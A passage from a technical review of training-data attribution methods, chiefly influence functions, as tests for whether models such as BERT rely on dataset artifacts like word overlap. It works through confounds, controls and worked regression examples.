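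The theory does not guarantee accurate scores for a network like BERT, so Han and colleagues first checked them by retraining. They removed the 10% of training pairs with the most positive scores for a test input, retrained BERT and recorded its confidence in the original answer. Their script, *run_influence.sh*, repeats this for each of the 30 inputs with five random seeds. Confidence fell by 11.62 percentage points on average, whereas removing a random 10% raised it by 0.13 points. In a parallel experiment on film-review sentiment, confidence fell by 6.00 points after the targeted removal and by 1.67 points after the random one.

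The check supports the positive end of the ranking much better than the negative end. Removing the most negative 10% in NLI raised confidence by 2.01 points (±1.44), not clearly more than random removal did (±1.07). BERT's confidence may already have been too high to rise much. The comparison has a weakness even at the positive end, because examples that support an answer tend to have that answer as their label. Removing 1,000 of them makes the label rarer in training, which alone could lower the model's confidence, while removing a random 10% leaves the mix of labels about the same. Removing random examples with matching labels would have been a fairer comparison.

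One test input has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager", which BERT correctly labeled "entailment". The four most supportive training pairs all had that label and high word overlap. One paired a sentence with an exact copy of itself, and another changed "Inverse price caps" to "Inward caps on price". The most opposing pairs also had high overlap but the label "non-entailment". Han and colleagues took this as a sign that BERT might be using word overlap instead of the relation between active and passive sentences. But a few of these pairs also reverse the order of phrases, as the test input does, so they don't rule out that BERT had learned something about word order.

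### The quadratic measure

To turn this impression into a number, Han and colleagues plotted the 10,000 training pairs for each test input. Each point combines a pair's rescaled influence score sᵢ with its overlap rate oᵢ, which is 1 if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. They then fitted a quadratic curve to the points:

$$o_i\approx a\,s_i^2+b\,s_i+c.$$

If the coefficient a is positive, the curve is U-shaped, and overlap is higher at both extremes of the ranking than in the middle. For a feature unrelated to influence, a should be about zero. A negative value means the feature is most common among the least influential examples.

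Han and colleagues expected overlap among both the most supportive and the most opposing training examples, because strongly opposing examples affect a prediction as much as strongly supportive ones. In the logistic regression formula, a shared feature increases the magnitude of a score, and the training pair's label determines its sign. High-overlap entailment pairs would therefore support an "entailment" answer to a high-overlap test input, and high-overlap non-entailment pairs would oppose it.

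Pairs that have complete overlap but break the overlap rule are rare. Based on McCoy and colleagues' counts for all of MultiNLI, a random 10,000 pairs would include about 7 of them, compared with about 55 that have complete overlap and fit the rule. But a model that had learned the rule would fit those 7 badly, and their large residuals would make their scores more extreme. A few exceptions could therefore make overlap common at the opposing end of the ranking.

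The table shows the average coefficients, multiplied by 1,000. Han and colleagues also computed a coefficient for negation, which McCoy and colleagues had mentioned as another possible artifact, one that points to non-entailment.

| Test inputs | Overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS pairs predicted "entailment" | 3.28 | |
| HANS pairs predicted "non-entailment" | 3.30 | |
| 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 0.65 | |
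| HANS entailment pairs, original | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with negated hypotheses | 0.53 | 0.27 |

A coefficient of 3.28 × 10⁻³ has a sizable effect at extreme scores. The quadratic term adds about 8 percentage points of overlap for a training pair whose score is five standard deviations from the mean, and 33 points at ten standard deviations. With the coefficient for ordinary MultiNLI pairs, it adds under 2 points and about 7 points, respectively.

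Han and colleagues give no error bars for these averages. The fit is also sensitive to outliers, because squaring the scores means the few most extreme training pairs strongly affect the value of a. If an artifact occurred mostly at one end of the ranking, part of the effect would appear in the slope, b, which the measure does not include.

### The same coefficient for both answers

BERT sometimes labelled a HANS pair "non-entailment" even though the pair had complete overlap. Han and colleagues asked whether the model had failed to detect the overlap in those cases. The average coefficient was almost the same for "non-entailment" answers (3.30) as for "entailment" answers (3.28), so they concluded that the model still detected the artifact.

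That may be right, but the coefficient could hardly have shown a difference due to the answer itself. Let f be the log-odds that the model gives to entailment for a test input, and p the corresponding probability. The gradients of the loss for the two possible answers are

$$\nabla L_{\text{entailment}}=-(1-p)\nabla f,\qquad \nabla L_{\text{non-entailment}}=p\,\nabla f.$$

The test gradients for the two answers point in opposite directions. An influence score is proportional to the test gradient, so explaining the other answer multiplies all 10,000 scores by the same negative number. Rescaling the scores to a standard deviation of one removes the size of that number, and squaring them removes its sign. For a given test input, the value of *a* is therefore the same whichever answer the investigator explains, apart from random error in the LiSSA estimate.

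Different inputs can still have different coefficients, because ∇f differs between them. The similar averages suggest that more training on high-overlap pairs would shift BERT's log-odds in both groups of inputs, but they don't show that overlap determined the answer in either group. BERT might have relied on overlap even when it answered "non-entailment", with some other feature outweighing it, or it might not have relied on overlap at all. Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing the overlap in the input and checking whether f changes.

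### HANS pairs and ordinary pairs

The coefficient for ordinary MultiNLI pairs was about a fifth of that for HANS pairs. Han and colleagues concluded that the model relies less on overlap when classifying natural examples. This is plausible, since natural sentences give the model more cues than HANS's short templates do.

Resemblance between test and training pairs would give the same result, though. Every HANS pair has complete lexical overlap, and most MultiNLI pairs do not. Scores can favour training pairs that share a feature with the test input even if the model doesn't use that feature, so high-overlap training pairs would score highly for high-overlap test inputs. A mixed set of test inputs would give a weaker pattern even if the model relied on overlap equally for both sets. A simple check would have been to compute the coefficients for ordinary MultiNLI pairs grouped by their own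 overlap.

A follow-up shows that choosing training pairs by resemblance alone can raise their overlap rate. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) sampled 1,000 HANS pairs and looked at those that BERT wrongly labelled "entailment". They used several attribution methods to find the ten most influential training pairs for each test input, then averaged the overlap rates of those pairs. The rate was 0.40 for random training pairs and 0.57 for nearest neighbours, the training pairs with the most similar activations just before BERT's output layer. The nearest-neighbour search uses no gradients or training labels, so it doesn't estimate an effect of training, yet it found slightly more overlap than any of the gradient methods.

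When Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a separate model, not fine-tuned on the task, to compare sentences, the rate was only 0.41. The fine-tuned BERT must therefore have encoded overlap, or something correlated with it, in a way that a general measure of sentence similarity did not. This makes it more likely that BERT relied on that information, but does not establish that it did.

The follow-up found less support for the scores that Han and colleagues used. Plain influence scores reached only 0.44, against 0.56 for a version that divides out the size of the gradients. The two results need not conflict, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues computed the scores for the last layer only and looked at ten examples instead of fitting a curve to 10,000, though they also found that scores for the last layer agreed closely with scores for the last five. Still, if BERT was using overlap in these mistakes,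 one would expect more overlap in the top ten examples.

They traced the weakness to training examples with very large gradients, which ranked as most influential for any test input. In one check, they used MultiNLI training pairs as test inputs, since a pair should be highly influential for itself. Plain influence scores put the pair in its own top ten only 0.01% of the time, while normalised scores ranked it first 92.5% of the time. A few such outliers could produce a large quadratic coefficient if they had high overlap. But they can't fully explain Han and colleagues' results, because they would have given ordinary MultiNLI pairs a similar coefficient.

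### Negating the hypothesis

The negation experiment comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it changes the test inputs and keeps the model fixed. Han and colleagues negated by hand the hypothesis in each HANS pair whose correct label was entailment, which changed the correct label to non-entailment. The overlap coefficient fell by more than four-fifths, and the negation coefficient went from negative to positive. They read this as competition between two artifacts, with BERT detecting negation and giving less weight to overlap.

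The edit changed overlap, so resemblance in overlap could explain the large fall. In their example, the premise is "The lawyers saw the professor behind the bankers", and the edit changes the hypothesis from "The lawyers saw the professor" to "The lawyers did not see the professor". All five words of the original hypothesis occur in the premise, but *did*, *not* and *see* do not, so overlap drops from 100% to 4 words in 7, or 57%. The edited pair resembles high-overlap training pairs less and pairs with negation more, and both coefficients moved accordingly.

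Some evidence against resemblance remains after this correction. An overlap of 57% is still well above the 40% that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found for random MultiNLI pairs. If a test input's own overlap were all that mattered, the negated HANS pairs should have a higher coefficient than ordinary MultiNLI pairs, but theirs was slightly lower (0.53 against 0.65). This supports Han and colleagues' reading only weakly, because the coefficients have no error bars and the 0.53 comes from only about 15 pairs.

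Because the scores are rescaled, larger scores for training pairs with one feature can also lower the coefficient of another feature. Suppose the edit gives very large scores to training pairs with negation and leaves the raw scores of high-overlap pairs unchanged. The standard deviation rises, so the high-overlap pairs move towards the middle of the rescaled distribution. The overlap coefficient can then fall even though the estimated effect of those pairs on the prediction has not.

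Other small edits can also change the rankings a lot. In another part of their study, Han and colleagues deleted one word from each NLI test input, chosen by its saliency score, which estimates how much the word contributed to the answer. They then recomputed the influence scores. Deleting a word of median saliency left 79.3% of the ten most influential examples in place, but deleting the word that counted most against the answer left only 33.0%. To attribute the fall in the overlap coefficient to negation, one would want to compare it with the fall caused by an edit of similar size that adds no negation.

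A 2026 method makes this kind of comparison more carefully. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, start from two sentences that differ only in the property of interest, a correct sentence s⁺ and an incorrect one s⁻. They score each training example z by its influence contrast,

$$\Delta\mathcal I(z)=\mathcal I(z,s^+)-\mathcal I(z,s^-),$$

so that influence which the two sentences share cancels out. They also made sure that the training data with the property really had taught it. They trained small language models with and without the relevant sentences and kept only test items that the full model got right and the other got wrong. One of their properties was the use of words like *anymore*, which normally need a negation. Removing the relevant sentences cut the largest model's accuracy on this from 86% to 54%, where chance is 50%.

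Training sentences with the grammatical property had a higher average contrast than the rest for the large majority of combinations of property, scoring method and model size. This supports the general idea behind Han and colleagues' test. The top ten examples were much more mixed. In the largest model, the share that contained the property reached between 30% and 86%, depending on the property. For facts such as a country's capital, the share was at most 35%. Many of the other top examples contained part of the property, such as a negation without a word like *anymore*. For that property and for reflexives such as *himself*, ranking by the correct sentence alone did not work well, so Sindlinger and colleagues needed the contrast.

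These are properties of the language, not artifacts, but the same procedure would also work for word overlap. An investigator could pair a HANS input with a paraphrase that has less overlap, then check whether high-overlap training pairs have a larger contrast than others.

### Comparing training pairs with the same label

A training pair can have an extreme influence score because of its label or its overlap, and the quadratic measure does not separate the two. In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) separated them by comparing only training examples with the same label as the test input. Their measure, the confound influence difference, is the average influence of the same-label examples that share the test input's artifact minus the average influence of those that do not. They scored influence by the cosine similarity between gradients so that outliers with large gradients would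 not dominate.

They tested it on a planted shortcut. BERT had to classify 1,500 sentences as short (15 words on average) or long (25 words on average). Each sentence began with "Negative." or "Positive.", and in 90% of cases "Negative." went with a short sentence and "Positive." with a long one. Averaged over 40 sentences, the difference was 0.093 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.019 for a control model trained on the same sentences without the added words. The shortcut also lowered accuracy. On test data where the added words were uninformative, the first model got 76.0% right, compared with 85.0% for a model trained without those words.

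The control model doesn't separate reliance on the added words from resemblance between sentences that share them, because deleting the words removed both. Adding the words at random, regardless of label, would have been better. Sentences would still have shared a first word, but that word would have carried no information about the label.

Han and Tsvetkov also trained a third model that comes closer to such a control. They left the added words in place and alternated ordinary training with steps that directly reduced the influence difference. The difference fell to 0.035, and accuracy rose to 80.5%. The sentences resembled one another as much as before, but the model now did better without help from the added words. This suggests that the measure tracks reliance on those words to some degree. The evidence would be stronger if they had reduced reliance in some other way, because these training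 steps directly changed the measure itself.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Han and colleagues call finding an artifact in the most influential examples "a *necessary* but not *sufficient* condition" for concluding that the model exploited it.

"Necessary" means that whenever a model uses an artifact in a prediction, the artifact will be concentrated among the influential examples for that prediction. If this were always true, an investigator who found no such concentration could rule the artifact out. A single shortcut that a model demonstrably used, but that was not concentrated among the influential examples, would refute the claim. Han and colleagues assumed it when they designed the test, and their experiment could not confirm it because they had no independent measure of whether BERT used overlap in each of the 30 inputs. The near-random overlap that Pezeshkpour and colleagues got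 from plain influence scores already gives reason to doubt it.

"Not sufficient" is a more modest claim. It means that an artifact can be concentrated among the influential examples for a prediction even when the model did not use the artifact to make that prediction. One such case is enough to establish this, and an obvious way for it to arise is that the influential examples resemble the test input.

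The two claims would make the test much better at ruling out the use of an artifact than at confirming it. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model used overlap in some prediction, and suppose the pattern would appear in half of the cases where the model did not. If the pattern always appears when the model used overlap, seeing it raises the probability of use to only 67%, while not seeing it lowers the probability to zero. If the pattern can be missing even when the model used overlap, not seeing it no longer rules out use.

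Han and colleagues therefore suggest using the test as a first step and looking at a larger set of possible artifacts. A natural next step is to edit inputs as Ravuru and Srivastava did. The procedure Pezeshkpour and colleagues propose for combining feature and instance attribution also ends with such edits to held-out inputs.

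## Other causes of the same pattern

A small linear regression shows that a feature can be concentrated among the influential examples even if the model ignores it completely.

### A regression that ignores the feature

Suppose each training example has a core feature c, which is 1 or −1, and a candidate artifact a, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The label is y = c + noise, where the noise is 0.2 or −0.2, and eight examples cover every combination once. The model has no intercept:

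$$\hat y = w_c\,c + w_a\,a.$$

Training minimises the average of ½(y − ŷ)². Because the examples are balanced, a is uncorrelated with both c and the noise, so the fitted weights are exactly w_c = 1 and w_a = 0. Strictly speaking, a is not an artifact, because it carries no information about the label.

The Hessian H is diagonal, with entries 1 for c and ½ for a, and each example's residual is its noise. Extra weight on example i therefore changes w_c at the rate cᵢ × noiseᵢ and w_a at the rate 2aᵢ × noiseᵢ. The prediction for the test input c = 1, a = 1 is the sum of the two weights, so its influence scores are

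$$\mathcal I_i=(c_i+2a_i)\times\text{noise}_i.$$

| c | a | Noise | Influence on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Both scores of size 0.6 belong to examples with the artifact, while only two of the six scores of size 0.2 do. After the usual rescaling, the quadratic measure of Han and colleagues is 0.25, which indicates a clear U-shape. But deleting the artifact from the test input leaves the prediction at exactly 1.

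Estimation error is not the cause. Retraining without the first example in the table lowers the prediction by 0.12, while retraining without any of the four examples that lack the artifact changes it by only 0.03. The retrained model also has a weight of −0.08 on a, so the scores correctly identify which examples could give the artifact some weight.

The scores would not change even if the model did use the artifact. If the labels are y = c + 0.5a + noise, the fitted weights become 1 and 0.5, and deleting the artifact from the test input lowers the prediction from 1.5 to 1. But the residuals still equal the noise, so all eight scores are unchanged. In this regression, the pattern is therefore not evidence for or against whether the model relies on the artifact.

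Comparing two versions of the test input, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with pairs of sentences, doesn't help here either. The scores for the version with c = 1, a = 0 are cᵢ × noiseᵢ, and subtracting them from the other version's scores leaves 2aᵢ × noiseᵢ. This difference is nonzero only for examples with the artifact, whether or not the model uses the artifact.

The pattern is more informative about a deep network for two reasons. The network's gradients depend on what its activations encode, and a network that does not use a feature may barely encode it. A classifier's residuals also depend on the rule it has learned, since a classifier that relies on a shortcut fits the exceptions badly. The pattern is therefore usually some evidence about a network, but its strength depends on which other explanations an investigator has excluded.

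### Resemblance to the test input

The regression produces the pattern only because the test input has the feature. The test input c = 1, a = 0 gets the same prediction, but all eight scores then have size 0.2, so the pattern disappears.

Ranking training examples with a method that has no access to the model can show how well resemblance alone identifies relevant examples. BM25, a standard search formula, scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) compared it with attribution methods in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences, then tested how highly each method ranked the sentences that stated facts the model had learned during fine-tuning.

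The measure was mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so a perfect method scores 1. BM25 scored 0.78, the best version of TracIn 0.62, and similarity between activations 0.64. Activations from the embedding layer, where words enter the network, worked best, which suggests that much of their success also came from word matching.

The order reversed, with TracIn scoring 1.00 and BM25 0.88, when Akyürek and colleagues used invented facts and varied the entity names so that the query and the training examples shared fewer words. The invented facts also removed another disadvantage for TracIn. If a model has partly learned a fact before fine-tuning, its gradients on sentences stating that fact may be too small for TracIn to detect.

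*TRAK* (2023) later confirmed BM25's lead on the real facts, with scores of 0.77 for BM25, 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn. But the paper distinguishes finding text that supports a statement from finding the text that caused the model to produce it, and only the latter matters for shortcuts.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured both whether retrieved passages supported a fact and how much they affected the model's predictions. They searched all 365 million passages in the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model for the sources of 5,415 facts. BM25 was again better at finding supporting passages, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 against 0.34 for TrackStar. They then gave the finished model one extra training step on each retrieved passage. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the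 answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, and BM25's by 0.83. In a smaller search limited to Wikipedia sentences, even sentences known to state the fact raised the probability less than the sentences TrackStar retrieved (0.52 points against 0.90).

Gradient methods therefore detect something about the model that word matching misses. However, the comparison favours them because it measures the effect of one training step, which is close to what a gradient product estimates. It also tests how the finished model would respond to that step, which may differ from how the model originally learned the fact.

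More recent results depend heavily on how the test data are built. *DATE-LM* (2025) consistently corrupts the labels so that shared words no longer lead to the right examples, and attribution methods then beat BM25. BM25 did well in Yu and colleagues' experiments with invented facts because each fact had distinctive words. Yu and colleagues also used Akyürek and colleagues' real facts, removing the highest-ranked documents and retraining the model. Accuracy fell by 8% when they ranked documents with standard TRAK scores, but by 40% when they used log-odds gradients. Some of BM25's earlier advantage may therefore come from poor implementations of the gradient methods.

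The simplest control for a suspected artifact is to count how often it occurs among the training examples that a word-matching or general sentence-similarity search retrieves. If it is as common there as among the influential examples, its presence in the influential examples provides little evidence about the model. But a search controls only for the kind of similarity it measures. BM25 could retrieve training pairs that share a HANS pair's vocabulary but not the overlap between its two sentences, so an investigator also needs a comparison set of training pairs chosen for their overlap.

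An untrained network is another control, because it cannot have learned a shortcut. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared rankings from trained and randomly initialised networks. For gradient-based scores the correlation was close to zero, so these scores depend on training. An investigator can also check whether the artifact is concentrated in the untrained network's ranking. If it is, resemblance is a likely explanation.

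Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, blame part of the problem on using a single test input, which tends to bring up training examples with similar wording. Instead of the test loss, they attribute the strength of a chosen direction v in the network's activations, such as one found by a probe:

$$\mathcal I_v(z_i)=\nabla_\theta\big(v^\top a(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i),$$

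where a(x_test) denotes the activations for the test input. They tested this on four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were harmful, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Removing the examples that this method ranked highest reduced the "evil" behaviour of the retrained model more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. A direction for word overlap could be used in the same way. It would identify examples that strengthen the model's encoding of overlap, but the model might still not use that encoding to answer.

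### A shared label

Many attribution methods give higher scores to training examples with the same label as the prediction they explain. An artifact is by definition more common with some labels than with others, so this bias alone can make it common among the influential examples.

In the MultiNLI training set, about 0.6% of all pairs have complete overlap, compared with about 1.6% of entailment pairs. Entailment pairs make up about a third of the set. A random sample of them would therefore have complete overlap more than twice as often as the full training set, even though choosing the sample requires no information about the model.

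Hanawa and colleagues proposed two tests of whether a method's top-ranked example is a plausible explanation. In the identical-class test, the example's label must match the model's prediction. For the identical-subclass test, they randomly merged the original classes into two groups and trained a model to tell the groups apart. The top-ranked example then had to come from the test input's original class, which the training labels no longer identified. According to *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), random scores would pass either test 1/C of the time with C equally common classes.

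The table gives average pass rates over Hanawa and colleagues' experiments, which covered images, text and tabular data.

| Method | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Influence functions | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of last-layer activations | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |

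They recommend gradient cosine on this basis, and Bacha and George cite the results as a reason for choosing it. But the tests measure whether an explanation would convince a user. A pass rate of 0.996 on the identical-class test is a warning for shortcut detection, because the top example almost always has the same label as the test input and contains that label's artifacts.

For a linear classifier, Hanawa and colleagues show where this comes from. Let r be the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Gradient cosine then splits into two factors:

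$$\cos(\nabla L,\nabla L')=\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x').$$

The factor cos(r, r′) is never negative when the labels agree and can be negative when they differ. In experiments, this factor alone did about as well as chance on the identical-subclass test. Passing that test requires information from the rest of the gradient, so the test is closer to a measure of resemblance. Even a comparison of raw inputs passed it 62% of the time.

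Comparing training examples that share a label, as Han and Tsvetkov did, controls for the label. Akyürek and colleagues tested a related baseline that gives the same score to every training example with the right answer and zero to the rest. It scored 0.15 on the real facts, far below TracIn's 0.62, so shared answers explain little of TracIn's success there. The equivalent check for overlap is to compare the influential entailment pairs with random entailment pairs.

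The label's effect on overlap is less likely to distort the quadratic measure than a count over the top ten. If only the label mattered, overlap would be more common at the supporting end of the ranking and less common at the opposing end, which would tilt the fitted curve without making it U-shaped.

### Core features that accompany the artifact

A training pair whose second sentence copies words from the first could influence a prediction because the words overlap or because the first sentence entails the second. Researchers who use gradients to choose training data disagree over a similar ambiguity. Some hold that similar gradients indicate a shared skill, and others that they indicate a shared format. The two views often lead to the same predictions in ordinary data, because knowledge tests tend to be multiple choice.

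Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, separated form from content by writing the questions of each of five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The benchmarks covered trivia, reading comprehension, mathematics, science and code. The formats were of three kinds: yes-or-no judgments, choices among four options, and answers in JSON, a structured data format. They computed the cosine between the gradients of each pair of the resulting 35 datasets and corrected it for noise within each dataset.

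Gradients from different tasks with the same class of format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, while those from the same questions in different classes of format had a similarity of about zero. This held across eight models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The gradients excluded the parameters that represent individual words, so shared answer words could not directly explain the similarity.

These results suggest that when mathematics problems are among the most influential examples for a mathematics question, the answer format, rather than mathematical skill, could be responsible. They don't show that the models rely on format to choose their answers, because gradient similarity doesn't measure reliance.

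The same design would work for word overlap. Ideally, the training data would contain entailed and non-entailed pairs with both high and low overlap, and the investigator would compare influence across all four groups. In MultiNLI, every correctly labelled entailment pair has the core feature, so comparing high- and low-overlap pairs within that label keeps the core feature constant.

More specific features can still accompany word overlap. For example, a hypothesis copied from its premise also keeps the premise's word order, requires no outside knowledge and is usually an easy entailment. Influence due to any of these features would look like influence due to overlap. Investigators need to match the two groups they compare on such features or write training pairs that vary overlap and these features independently.

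### How common the feature is

In about 39% of MultiNLI's entailment pairs, the two sentences share more than half their words. Ten entailment pairs chosen at random would therefore include about four with this much overlap, so finding four among the ten most influential is not evidence of shortcut learning. Dividing the artifact's share of the influential examples by its share of the training data corrects for this.

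Kim and colleagues compared how common different answer formats were in the data chosen by LESS and in the full pool. LESS, introduced in *LESS* (2024), selects fine-tuning data by gradient similarity. For each of three target benchmarks, it had selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples. When the target was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the selection as in the pool, but they made up only about 3% of the selection because they were just 0.9% of the pool. Long free-form answers made up about 14% of the selection, although LESS chose them at only a fifth of the rate expected by chance. Raw counts would therefore have wrongly suggested that LESS favored long answers over single-letter ones.

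Dividing by the base rate doesn't solve everything, because influence scores can also favour rare features. In the regression above, suppose that a fraction p of the training examples has the artifact and everything else stays balanced. The Hessian's entry for a is then p, and the scores become

$$\mathcal I_i=\Big(c_i+\frac{a_i}{p}\Big)\times\text{noise}_i.$$

If one example in ten has the artifact, the scores of those examples are 9 or 11 times as large as those of the others, even though the model gives the artifact no weight. Few examples constrain the weight of a rare feature, so each of them could change that weight a lot. A better control is therefore an irrelevant feature that is about as common as the suspected artifact and also occurs in the test input.

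### Outliers and mislabelled examples

Hanawa and colleagues explain why an example with a very large gradient can rank high for almost any test input. They write the influence score as a dot product of two vectors φ, where φ is the gradient after multiplication by H^(−1/2). A training example j outranks a better match i whenever

$$\lVert\varphi_i\rVert<\lVert\varphi_j\rVert\,\cos(\varphi_{\text{test}},\varphi_j).$$

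If φⱼ is long enough, a training example can receive a high attribution score even when the cosine is only slightly above zero. One study found that influence functions and Grad-Dot picked almost exclusively examples with extreme lengths. These examples are often mislabelled or unusual, which is why Zhu and Cangelosi treat detecting wrong labels as an application of influence functions. But if they contain an artifact more often than other examples, the artifact will appear to influence every prediction.

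In Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, the proposed answer is relative influence. They look for the training example that would change the test loss most if the model as a whole could change only by a fixed small amount. There are two versions, which differ in how they measure the change to the model. With gᵢ for the gradient of training example i, they are

$$\frac{\mathcal I(z_i,z_{\text{test}})}{\lVert H^{-1}g_i\rVert}
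\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\frac{\mathcal I(z_i,z_{\text{test}})}{\sqrt{g_i^{\top}H^{-1}g_i}}.$$

The first limits how far the parameters move. Extra weight ε on example i moves them by about ε‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖, so the largest allowed ε is inversely proportional to ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖, which is why this norm appears in the denominator. The second limits the expected change in the model's losses. It replaces H with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to its parameters. The two matrices are nearly equal for a model that fits its data well.

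Barshan and colleagues looked for the most helpful training image for each of 10,000 test images, using a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Ordinary influence functions returned only 2,279 different images, and the model gave their correct labels an average probability of 0.43. The first version of relative influence returned 8,264 different images, with an average probability of 0.92. In another test, a model that guesses the language of a surname answered "Russian" for *Vasyukov*. Ordinary influence functions returned Russian names that the model had mistaken for Japanese, while relative influence returned Russian names ending in *-kov*.

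They also retrained a classifier of handwritten digits without the top example for each of 100 test images. Removing the examples chosen by ordinary influence raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 for relative influence. The side effects on the training losses were about one-eleventh as large with relative influence. Relative influence therefore keeps most of the effect on the test input while avoiding examples that affect losses across the training set.

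Relative influence doesn't remove the effect of resemblance, and may increase it. For the digit classifier, 26–35% of the examples selected using relative influence were also among the test image's nearest neighbours, compared with 1.3–2.7% for ordinary influence. For the convolutional network, the figures were 2.6–5.6% for relative influence and 0.7–1.2% for ordinary influence.

The eight-example regression has the same problem. With the first version of relative influence, the quadratic coefficient falls from 0.25 to zero, but the two examples that match the test input on both features still have the largest scores, with a magnitude of 1.34. The four examples without the artifact have scores of magnitude 1, and the other two examples with the artifact have scores of magnitude 0.45. With the second version, the quadratic coefficient is still 0.22. The model is the same in every case, so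 these differences reflect only the choice of denominator.

Relative influence can also hide useful evidence, such as large gradients on the MultiNLI pairs that break the overlap rule. Barshan and colleagues suggest that someone debugging a dataset may want both kinds of ranking. Another check is to compute influence for unrelated test inputs that lack the artifact. If the same training examples dominate those rankings too, they are weak evidence of how the model used the artifact in any one prediction.

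### Text length

Gradient size can vary greatly with text length, which can bias rankings toward short or long texts depending on how a method combines the individual words. *LESS* averages the loss over the words of an answer, so shorter answers have larger gradients and rank too high. Chang and colleagues summed the gradients instead, and long irrelevant passages often ranked at the top. Both methods therefore divide each gradient by its norm. In Chang and colleagues' search of the full training data, this raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.003 to 0.252.

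Some of the problem remained after this correction. When the model wrongly answered that the title *Présent* is in English, one of TrackStar's top three passages was a notice that a web page was available only in English and a few other languages, repeated many times. Each repetition adds a little to the score, so a passage can rank high without containing much relevant information.

A classifier such as BERT produces one label per input, so there are no output words to average or add over. Length can still matter, because short hypotheses are more likely to consist entirely of words from their premise. Length may also be a shortcut itself. In *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), language models saw short examples of one class and long examples of another. Their accuracy on HANS then fell for inputs whose length didn't match the examples of their class. Models learned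 such a bias even when the average lengths differed by only a few words or word parts.

An investigator who suspects that overlap explains the pattern should also test whether length does. One way is to compare high- and low-overlap training pairs of about the same length. Another is to include length when fitting the curve of overlap against influence, and see whether the U-shape remains.

### Duplicates and shared sources

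Two identical training examples with the same label have identical gradients, so any gradient-based method gives them the same score. If an influential example occurs five times in the training data with the same label, its copies can fill half of the top ten. Together they are only one piece of evidence for whatever artifact the example contains, so investigators should merge exact and near duplicates before counting.

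Attribution methods can miss the relevant training documents when many of them teach the same thing in different words. When Yu and colleagues taught a model each invented fact through a single document, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, fewer than 10% of its top 50 were right. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. If many varied examples teach a shortcut, their absence from the top of the ranking may therefore be only weak evidence that the model didn't learn it.

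Examples from the same source also tend to share unrelated features. A crowd worker who often copies from the premise may also prefer short sentences or certain words. If the model learns to use either of these features, that worker's examples could become influential, and the influential examples could then have high overlap with their premises even if the model does not rely on overlap.

Kim and colleagues analyzed the examples that LESS selected from a pool of four datasets. Short answers made up 25.1% of the pool but 54.4% of one dataset, Flan V2. For TydiQA, a benchmark with short answers, LESS selected short answers at 1.9 times their share of the pool. Choosing Flan V2 examples at random would have given a ratio of 2.2, so a preference for that dataset could account for the whole result. Such a preference couldn't account for how often LESS selected single-letter answers for MMLU,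 which was 3.7 times their share of the pool. Single-letter answers make up 1.6% of Flan V2, so choosing from it at random would give a ratio of only about 1.8.

If the training data includes each example's source, such as a dataset, genre or crowd worker, an investigator can check any artifact by comparing the influential examples with others from the same source. If the artifact is no more common among the influential examples than among the others, another feature of that source may explain their influence.

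### Trying many candidate artifacts

Someone who reads the ten most influential examples and then looks for a common feature will usually find one. Suppose a feature occurs in 40% of the training examples and is unrelated to influence. The probability that at least seven of the top ten contain it is about 5.5%. If the investigator checks 20 such features, each independent of the others, the probability that at least one of them appears in seven or more of the top ten is about 68%.

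A simple correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% by testing each feature at the 0.25% level. A feature must then appear in nine of the top ten examples instead of seven. The calculation treats the ten examples as independent, so duplicates or a shared source would make false alarms more likely than calculated.

Han and colleagues sensibly advise looking at a larger set of possible artifacts, but every addition makes a chance match more likely. The risk grows if the investigator can also change how a feature is measured after seeing the ranking, for instance by moving the cutoff for high overlap. The best protection is to use some test inputs to find a candidate artifact, fix its definition and the size of the top group, and then repeat the count on test inputs not used for those choices.

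## When a shortcut is used but does not show in the ranking

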